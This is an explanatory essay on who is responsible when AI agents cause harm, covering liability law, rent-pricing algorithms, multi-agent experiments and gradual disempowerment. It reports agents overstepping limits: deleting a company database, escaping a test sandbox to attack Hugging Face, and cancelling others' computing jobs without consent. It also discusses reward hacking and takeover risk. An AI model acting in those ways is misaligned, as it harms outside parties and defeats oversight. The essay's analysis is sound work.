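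Others reject the gap. Chan and colleagues cite Goetze (2022), who accepts that engineers are far removed from what their autonomous systems eventually do but insists that human designers must still answer for them. Chan and colleagues agree, and compare the people behind an agent to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. A delivery firm that hires a driver without checking his licence is at fault for that decision, even if it didn't foresee a particular crash. Similarly, a company chooses which agent to use, what access to give it and whether to test it first. Chan and colleagues also want scrutiny of the economic pressures and company culture behind such choices, so that the blame doesn't stop with one developer.

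The comparison works well for careless deployment but less well for harm that occurs despite reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if such care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to other people. A common economic test, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, treats someone as negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average:

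B < ΔP × L

Under the Hand formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if B < ΔP × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, ΔP is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an approval step costs a company $500 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100,000 loss from 2% to 1%. The step prevents $1,000 of harm a year on average, so skipping it would be negligent. Even with the step, a 1% annual chance of the loss remains. If that loss occurs, no one has been negligent, and the victim may have to bear it.

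Strict liability would compensate the victim by making someone pay for the harm even if they took reasonable care. It determines who pays without showing that anyone deserves blame, so it closes the gap in legal responsibility more fully than the gap in moral responsibility.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

When an automated system fails, the blame sometimes falls on a human operator who had limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

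Approval screens could easily have this effect. One example is the agent that asked to send an auditor the file report.csv, whose name gave no hint of the invoice details inside. The company's records would show that a reviewer approved the request, and an investigator might conclude that human error caused the leak. The company had decided how many requests the reviewer handled and how much she could see, yet it would seem to have done its duty by putting a person in charge.

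A supervisor can still deserve blame for approving a request if she had the information and time to judge it and the authority to refuse it, because her approval was then a real decision. The experiments on supervision suggest that many reviewers lack the information, the time or the authority. No one approved the deletion at PocketOS, so no one there could be blamed in this way. An approval prompt might have prevented the deletion, or a tired employee might have approved it and been named in the log.

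AI advice can also create moral crumple zones. A doctor who has two minutes to check each AI diagnosis may take the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching. But she still has to decide on the treatment herself, whereas an agent's supervisor can become responsible for an act simply by failing to stop it.

### Does the word "agent" hide the people responsible?

Some critics think that calling software an agent helps companies avoid blame. Chan and colleagues discuss writers who call AI agency a myth and argue that talking about software as if it were a person makes the technology seem mysterious and hides the people who built it, including poorly treated workers.

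Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, has a similar complaint. According to Brinsa, he promised in September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He also said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, records later showed that it had followed its instructions.

The title of Abdelwahab's post illustrates the critics' concern. It describes the customer's AI as wanting to destroy data, even though Abdelwahab admits in the post that Railway's own API made the deletion immediate and final.

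Chan and colleagues accept most of this criticism but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who think software cannot have agency won't recognise when they are giving up their own. The PocketOS case supports them, because the agent did not do what it had been told. An investigator who assumed the agent had followed its instructions would look for a bad one and might never ask why the good ones failed. However, Brinsa notes that the agent never exceeded the access people had given it.

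The two sides agree that humans are responsible and mainly dispute which mistake is more likely. In one survey that Chan and colleagues cite, people tended to hold developers, not the robots, responsible for the actions of fictional AI robots. The word "agent" may therefore mislead people less than critics fear, although a company's lawyers have more reason than survey respondents to use the word to shift responsibility away from the company.

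Reid and colleagues offer a sensible compromise. They write that agents "plan" and "negotiate", but explain that these words describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply understanding, intent or moral agency. They then identify who can act on each risk. Similarly, one could write that an agent deleted the database using a token that PocketOS had stored and Railway had not limited. This describes the loss of control and still identifies who could have prevented it.

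### Closing off one excuse in California

California now bars the kind of argument Air Canada made. AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill added, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm the claimant alleges. The section defines AI broadly enough to include advisory tools.

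The law may change fewer outcomes than this suggests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. Under the final text in the California Civil Code, defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far others were at fault.

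A company therefore can't argue that nobody is liable because its agent acted alone. It can still argue that no one could have foreseen what the agent did, which is close to Matthias's original point. In a case like PocketOS's, each company could also try to show that the others were more at fault.

### A court treats an agent as its user's tool

On 4 August 2026, a US federal appeals court issued the most prominent recent ruling on an agent's acts. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop for users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant violated its terms by entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. A lower court had barred the Assistant from Amazon's site in March.

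Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. The appeals court therefore had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

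The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the agent's help, and it lifted the ban. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

This approach treats someone who uses an agent much like someone who acts on advice. That is reasonable when the user asked the agent to shop on Amazon, but it would fit less well if the agent had done something the user never requested. The court left such cases open. It ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws, not on whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence under tort law. Cooley adds that the outcome could differ for an agent with more autonomy,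 or one whose developer's servers communicate directly with the website. A developer's liability might therefore depend on how data travels, even if the user sees no difference.

The ruling may also move some of the risk to users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how Perplexity's success affects its customers, since the court noted that Amazon can still regulate their access through its terms of service.

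### When no user asked for the act

Treating an agent as its user's tool doesn't help decide who is responsible when there is no user. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies' systems, and that it is legally unclear who is liable in such cases.

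US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports the law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that current law might hold nobody liable. This warning may be too broad for civil cases, where a victim can sue for negligence without proving intent. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan also argues that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, though criminal hacking laws may not.

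The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, reasoning that developers will be careful if they have to pay for harm. This works only if courts can hold someone liable, and members of Congress have proposed ways to make that easier. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Only Trahan's approach would cover the 1% chance of loss that remained after the company in the earlier example paid for its approval step.

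Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a different kind of duty by requiring agents to act loyally towards their users, according to a summary from his office (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). This could help a shopper whose agent favoured a seller, but it wouldn't by itself protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, since an agent can be loyal to its user and still harm other people.

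### Europe's delayed oversight duties

The EU's AI Act is meant to assign some responsibility before harm occurs. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

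None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The requirement to give reviewers authority and support could make moral crumple zones less common, because an employer that gave its reviewer no real power would be breaking the law. But a company could appoint a trained supervisor, give her a stop button and still send her more requests than she can judge. The duties also apply only to high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit assessment, so they would probably not cover an agent that maintains car-rental software.

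### When an agent hires people

Agents can also involve people who don't know what they are taking part in. Krook points out that an agent with a payment card can hire workers through platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. A newer site, RentAHuman, is designed for agents to hire people. One agent advertised there for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to its user outside a club in Barcelona. The site is opaque and some users call it a scam, so it shows that agents can hire people, but not that they commonly do.

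Krook worries that this could separate a crime from any criminal intent. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out what a competitor will charge at Christmas. The agent hires a tasker to collect an envelope from the competitor's back office and tells him the printer needs it back. The tasker takes the price lists, believing he has permission. The owner asked only for information, the tasker was deceived, and the agent can't legally have a guilty mind.

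If the owner had instead hired a human investigator who used the same trick, the investigator could be guilty even though the tasker was innocent. Under English law, someone who intentionally procures a crime can face the same charge as the person who carries it out. If an agent takes the investigator's place, the agent still does the planning, but nobody has the required intent.

Krook considers three situations, which differ in how serious this gap is. In the first, the user has a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it, as in the shop example. In the second, the user is anonymous and no one can establish their intent. In the third, the user tells a team of agents to commit a crime and the agents hire the taskers. The third user plainly has criminal intent, so the difficulty is tracing and proving it, and the anonymous user may have it too. Only in the first situation is it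 clear that no person intended a crime.

A chatbot can contribute to a crime just by encouraging someone to commit it. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. Krook argues that a human who had done this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. No one was held responsible for the encouragement, but a court could still sentence Chail for his own acts. If an agent deceives the person who carries out the crime, a court may not be able to sentence even that person.

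Krook proposes strict liability for users and taskers where the risks are common knowledge, along with offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. Krook rejects punishing the agent itself as impractical.

The case for strict liability is much stronger for users than for taskers. A user chooses to give an agent a payment card and can limit what it buys, while a tasker may see only one ordinary errand. Punishing taskers for a plan they couldn't see would make them moral crumple zones. Hiring platforms could instead require a named person to take responsibility for every job an agent posts, so that taskers know whom they are working for and police have someone to question.

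## How institutions can lose control to agents

Agents can cause harm through a single event that an investigator can trace, such as a deleted database or a stolen price list, but also through thousands of decisions that nobody would object to individually. If those decisions concern rents, hospital appointments or public spending, the institution that delegated them may no longer be able to explain or correct the overall result.

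Chan and colleagues call such a harm systemic when it pervades a society, and delayed when it appears some time after its cause. They gave the example of a rent-setting algorithm, which courts and economists have since examined closely.

### A few dollars a month on four million flats

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords use its algorithms for nearly one in four flats in multifamily buildings, according to the White House's *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024). The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, such as signed leases and renewal offers, to recommend what each should charge, and that built-in rules tended to push rents above what competition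 would produce.

A rent increase that would lose money for one landlord can increase the combined income of a group. In an invented example, a landlord lets 100 flats at $1,500 a month and considers adding $25 to each rent. If two tenants would leave, his monthly income would fall from $150,000 to $149,450, so he keeps the old rent. But if those tenants would move into empty flats across the street at $1,500 each, the landlord there would gain $3,000 a month. A program that advised both landlords and maximised their combined income would recommend the increase, so rents could rise without the landlords speaking to each other.

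In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) tested whether landlords using the same pricing software coordinated their rents, using data from 2005 to 2019 on 50 large US markets. Such software also helps landlords react faster to the market, so they had to separate that effect from coordination. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged less and filled more flats than those without it, as expected if they were reacting faster. But in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged more and had more empty flats. Faster reactions alone can't explain that combination, although higher costs in those neighbourhoods could.

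To address the question of costs, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled renters' choices in ten cities and compared two explanations of the rents landlords charged. Before RealPage bought its main rival in late 2017, landlords who used the same program priced as if they were maximising their joint profit. They found no significant sign of this between users of different programs, or for the merged company. The test covers only prices, so it can't show that anyone intended to collude or broke the law. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are examining whether shared information could have raised rents without collusion.

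The size of the effect is also unsettled. The paper, dated 18 February 2026, puts the extra rent at $25 a month on about 4.2 million flats, but slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented six days later give $53. The White House estimated $70 a month, a total of more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. A tenant could easily mistake any of these monthly increases for inflation.

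The courts have changed how RealPage's software works without deciding who was right. In May 2026, a federal judge approved the company's settlement with the Justice Department, Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage can no longer use competitors' confidential data to generate recommendations, with narrow exceptions, and it can train its models only on older data that does not come from active leases. The settlement required no admission of wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV, and North Carolina's own case continued.

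Renters also sued RealPage and many large landlords. A court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies deny all the allegations (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, official settlement website). The settlements total less than a tenth of the White House estimate for 2023 alone, though a settlement reflects the risks of a trial as well as the size of the harm.

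RealPage's software was mainly an advisory tool, because landlords could reject its recommendations. Systemic harm therefore doesn't require an agent. But the Justice Department's settlement also covers features that accept recommended prices automatically, and it requires each landlord to set the limits for automatic acceptance. When such a feature is on, the software is more like an agent, and a manager who might have thought a rent increase too steep may never see it.

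### One model in many places

Landlords could raise rents together because they got their recommendations from the same software. Agents could create a similar dependence in many other fields, because companies build them on a few language models. Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model would carry over to every agent built on it, and that one bad update could cause simultaneous failures in finance or critical infrastructure.

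Suppose 100 hospitals each use an agent to schedule patients, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, one agent fails on an average day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million, so patients can nearly always go elsewhere. If all the agents share a model and fail only when it does, the average is still one failure a day, but about once every 100 days all 100 fail at once. A hospital that checked only its own agent's record would see no difference between the two cases.

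Agents can also cause trouble together without any malfunction, by reacting to the same information in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a game in which agents chose between two roads. A shared forecast about what the others would do led them to crowd onto one road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In a mixed group of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

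Advice can also make people's choices converge. For example, a navigation app could send its users down the same road. But in this game, people tended to take the emptier road after the same warning that led the agents to avoid it. One game can't show how agents would behave in a real city or market, but it suggests that replacing many human decision-makers with similar agents could remove some useful disagreement.

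Stein describes a possible "agent bank run", in which financial agents withdraw money at the same time and leave banks short of cash. Agents could also flood government websites or emergency phone lines designed for people. Stein considers these risks mostly theoretical so far, but some regulators monitor how far critical organisations depend on a few models. This is sensible because an organisation can't discover a shared weakness by looking only at itself.

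### Nine agents and nobody in charge of safety

An organisation can also lose control of its own agents when it divides a job among them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's models.

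In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

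The two goals were incompatible. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and by how much. In a second task, they built a program that recommended 50 articles from a set of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. They had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting more views.

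| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Safety score for news, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

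A gap of 59 points means about 16 more missed cases among the 28 patients with sepsis. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company that tested only one agent, or a team on only one task, could therefore badly misjudge how safely a team would work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders may fail to help in an emergency. They had a language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than a single agent. Coders tended to stay within their assigned parts, which is often the right way to follow instructions but can leave nobody responsible for the whole program.

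Across the five models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing problems and fixing them, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because runs in which agents tried to fix problems may have differed in other ways. The link was also weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

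The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Peer review did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The table shows the average effect of other changes in the sepsis task.

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 points |
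| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Teams with a safety lead tested the program and fixed problems more often. The document had little effect on testing, but seems to have made coders more cautious with their own parts of the program. Using both the safety lead and the document was also the most reliable change in the news task, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. In a third set of tasks, teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical consulting proposals than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

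This evidence all comes from one company's models, on tasks where safety conflicted with another goal. There was also no human team for comparison, and nine people might have missed the same problems. If nine programmers had each asked a chatbot for one part of the program, somebody would still have had to put the parts together, and might have tested the result. Delegating the whole project to agents removes that person, so the organisation has to assign the checking explicitly.

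### Agents that work for different people

An organisation can appoint a safety lead because it controls the whole team. Reid and colleagues point out that this becomes harder when agents from several organisations meet. In a shared marketplace, each company controls only its own agents, and everyone depends on common rules. The open internet may have no central authority to set those rules.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when agents work for different people who share a scarce resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings. In some runs, one agent coordinated everyone's requests. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could send one another messages. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

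| Setting | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue before a release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients need places at a full clinic, and information arrives over several calls | Patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |
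| People share a meal order or booking | One person's specific request kept | About twice the separate agents' rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

The separate agents failed for different reasons in each setting. In the computing budget setting, many did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Some also interfered with other people's work. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or reduced others' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, but that would not help a researcher whose job had been cancelled.

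In the meal and booking scenarios, agents often acted before reading their messages. Other agents sent the crucial request to the agent completing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent received it in time in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers repeated runs in which Opus 5 had failed, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages led to success in 73%, compared with about 46% when they repeated the runs without this check.

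The clinic results show that separate agents can do better than a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, use relevant information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But giving every agent the same instructions may be impossible when the agents belong to different companies.

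The scenarios deliberately created competition for resources, so the results don't show how often agents would fail in ordinary use. People also quarrel over budgets and calendars without AI, and the experiment had no comparison group of people handling the same requests. If agents only gave advice, each researcher would still submit her own jobs, and might notice a colleague's urgent job in the queue and adjust. Delegation makes such informal adjustments less likely unless someone builds them into the system.

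A single coordinator did better in most of these tests, but using one has a political drawback because the researchers, patients or programmers would all depend on one system and on whoever decides what it should prioritise.

### How a community can lose power

Chan and colleagues define collective self-governance as the ability of a community, such as a neighbourhood or a country, to decide together how to run its affairs. Collective disempowerment is the loss of that ability. It can happen because people lose power altogether, or because power passes to a small group that controls the AI systems.

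A government could give power away deliberately, for example by letting an AI system set tax policy. Separate organisations could also give it away gradually, as each delegates another function. Each organisation might not consider the loss of collective control serious enough to stop delegating. Chan and colleagues emphasise that this loss isn't inevitable, because people would make each decision to delegate.

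Suppose a town council uses agents to schedule road repairs, allocate school places and inspect housing. After five years, residents ask why one district has worse roads, fuller schools and damper flats than the rest. Officials can give a reason for any single repair, such as traffic volume, but they can't explain why thousands of decisions left the same district behind. Chan and colleagues note that understanding one decision may reveal little about the long-term plan behind a series of them.

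Chan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar's "publicity requirement", which holds that people must be able to understand why those in authority make their decisions. If a government fails to meet it, the public's consent loses its moral force and the government's authority is no longer legitimate. By this standard, the council would have a problem even if every road repair were sensible, because residents could not judge the policy they were living under.

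This is a demanding standard, and human institutions often fall short of it. Most people couldn't explain how a central bank chose its latest interest rate, but they can read its published reasons, and their representatives can question the officials responsible. An agent can also generate reasons, but these may not match what produced its decisions. An institution can also fail to meet the standard when a system only gives advice, because an official who signs whatever it recommends without understanding it can't give the public a real explanation.

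Power can also concentrate among the people who build and run AI systems. Chan and colleagues cite the sociologists Burrell and Fourcade, who describe a "coding elite" of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors. This group already gains influence by controlling the algorithms behind widely used products. Agents could extend that influence to tasks that older software couldn't perform, such as running a business or deciding economic policy. The cost of training large models also favours a few big companies.

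The rental market is a small example. After RealPage bought its main rival in rent-pricing software, it supplied more than 95% of the landlords who used such software, according to Calder-Wang and Kim. In many markets, control of the software was far more concentrated than ownership of the buildings, so one company's design choices could affect rents in buildings with many different owners.

When power is concentrated, courts, regulators and voters at least have someone to hold to account. Holding anyone to account is much harder when hundreds of organisations have each delegated a small part of a decision to agents. A community could face both concentrated power and weak accountability if a few companies controlled the agents it depended on but could not explain what those agents were doing.

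### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how power passing away from people could end in catastrophe. Its argument has roughly five steps:

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need their labour, support and participation.
2. AI systems will become able to replace much of what people contribute.
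3. Competition will push institutions to use them.
4. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and controls such as votes and consumer choice will weaken.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture will reinforce one another until people can't reverse them.

No AI system in this argument has to seek power or disobey its owner.

The opening premise has some historical support. A strike puts pressure on an employer because the work stops, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. Political scientists have similarly argued that states that live on oil revenue may need less cooperation from their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments also support pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work. Institutions serve people partly because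 they need them, and it's hard to say how much of that service would continue without the need.

The claim that AI will replace most human contributions is still a forecast. Agents remain weaker on work that calls for judgment, and the software company that doubled its output with AI still needed its developers. This premise also depends on agents more than the rent case did, because replacing workers requires a system that can do their jobs, and one that only gives advice usually still needs a worker to act on it.

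Competition could make it costly for one company to keep employing people when its rivals don't. But governments already limit competition in ways that protect workers, for example by restricting child labour and working hours. Following a rule is much less of a disadvantage when every company has to follow it. The RealPage case shows that regulators can change the software a whole industry uses, but that they can be slow to do so. Landlords began adopting rent-setting software around 2005, and the main wave of lawsuits started in 2022. Regulation is harder still between rival countries, especially in military matters, because no government has authority over all of them.

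Law and ownership might still protect people if institutions stopped needing their work. A shareholder receives dividends from a company that has never employed her, and citizens don't lose the vote when they stop earning wages. A government could tax companies run largely by agents and share the proceeds. This is a serious objection to the claim that people must lose their influence when they lose their jobs. The objection is weaker if most people own few shares, or if agents also do the work of the courts, police and officials who enforce people's rights.

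People could also use AI to defend their interests. A tenants' group could have an agent compare thousands of rents and look for signs of coordination, or a resident could use one to challenge the council's decisions. This would give ordinary people help that only wealthy organisations could once afford. But buyers with weaker agents got worse prices in the negotiation experiments, so unequal access to good agents could preserve that imbalance. Paliskara and colleagues also found that a group can do badly when each agent works for its own user. Personal agents would be most useful if people could also combine them for a shared purpose.

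The final step, from a loss of influence to a permanent one, has the least support. Job losses could also lead to more human control, because people who lost their jobs would still have votes and might demand limits on AI while governments still depended on them. Timing would matter a great deal, since resisting would be easier early on, when the harm was still hard to see. A gradual loss of shared knowledge would make resistance harder, because fewer people would understand the institutions they wanted to change.

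The argument also depends on every step being true. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. These figures are only an illustration, and a much smaller chance of a permanent catastrophe would still matter. Someone can therefore accept that the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe is real and still doubt that it will end in permanent disempowerment.

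### Gradual loss and sudden takeover

Misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, might also take control against people's wishes. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He is concerned that models are learning reward hacking in training.

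Christiano's warning is a forecast by an experienced researcher. Agents have already broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems, as in the Hugging Face case, and Paliskara and colleagues also cite reports of agents hijacking a public wiki. These incidents show that agents can escape their limits and cause real damage, but they fall far short of taking control of a society, and we can't infer from them how likely a takeover is in three years.

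If every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, misaligned systems could not take over, but gradual disempowerment could still happen, because owners might want systems that make other people's work and consent unnecessary. Preventing gradual disempowerment would depend more on laws, ownership and public control than on better training.

Gradual disempowerment could also make a takeover easier. An institution that has replaced most of its staff with agents would have fewer people able to notice that something was wrong. If it then needed to shut down the agents, it might have nobody left who could do their work.

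## Whether keeping AI advisory would avoid the risks

If much of the danger comes from AI systems that act, one remedy is to limit AI to giving answers, plans and predictions, and have people carry out every action themselves. Researchers debated this idea years before today's agents existed. Current proposals range from a ban on the most autonomous systems to rules about single actions, such as a delay before a deletion becomes final.

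### Tools that turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for advisory AI in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. He thought the charity had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. In his description, both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool only displays the result, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one, and she can ask for another. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in almost all software, so even an extremely capable AI could run as a tool and would then have no reason to trick anyone.

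A system administrator who commented on the post doubted that AI tools would stay advisory. He routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once a program did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned from many errors how to do this safely, but the programs still surprised him.

The writer Gwern makes a more general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" is a figure of speech, since it is users and developers who prefer agents. One reason is speed. By a rule of engineering called Amdahl's law, speeding up part of a process helps less and less as the slowest remaining part comes to dominate. If a person's checking takes a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

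speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If a person's checking of the AI's work takes half the time, the process can never run more than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes. If checking takes 10%, an AI that does the rest nine times faster makes the whole process five times faster, but checking then takes up half of the remaining time. The better the AI, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer. The software company that doubled its output with AI fits this pattern, since people reviewed a shrinking share of its code changes.

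Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose what to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run next, and so get more from the same data. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

The argument about learning is a weaker objection to keeping AI advisory than it looks. Most of the choices Gwern lists, such as which parts of an input to focus on or which examples to train on, happen inside the computer. An AI research assistant that chooses its own searches gets many of the advantages of making such choices without being able to spend money or delete files. The argument about speed is harder to answer because it applies to exactly the actions a limit would prevent.

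In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that very capable AI must resemble a single mind pursuing its goals. He proposed thinking of it as a comprehensive set of services. Using separate services would avoid relying on one all-purpose agent, but a service that pays bills would still act rather than only advise.

### Who gains from building agents

Chan and colleagues list several incentives to build more agentic systems, including economic and military ones. Such systems need less human labour. An army whose systems wait for human decisions may also fear an enemy whose systems don't, so one country's adoption could push others into a race. Chan and colleagues think a total ban on highly autonomous military systems might be hard to maintain, and that it may be easier to stop the technology from spreading beyond a few advanced users.

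Prestige is also an incentive to build impressive systems, which advance researchers' careers, help companies attract talent, and let governments demonstrate what the state can do. Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. They add that agency can emerge without anyone intending it, as when models trained only to predict text proved able to reason in steps.

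Some incentives point the other way, because an agent that fails can cause its owner large losses. Chan and colleagues considered this barrier weak compared with the hype and investment behind AI. Payments are a good test of that judgment. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reported that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could buy things on their own because they were concerned that an agent could drain a bank account. Stein found that developers have since published many more tools that let agents make payments. According to Fortune (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls the pressure to automate work and reduce costs "irresistible".

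Such lists are open to the charge of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a course nobody can change and that this course determines what happens to society. Critics object that this belief excuses developers, removes the reason to regulate them, and ignores the social conditions that make a technology harmful. Chan and colleagues accept these dangers but reply that people can prepare for agents without believing they are inevitable. The same person can campaign to ban certain uses and also work on making them less harmful in case the campaign fails. They concede that work on reducing harm can make deployment seem inevitable, and recommend that researchers take care in how they present it.

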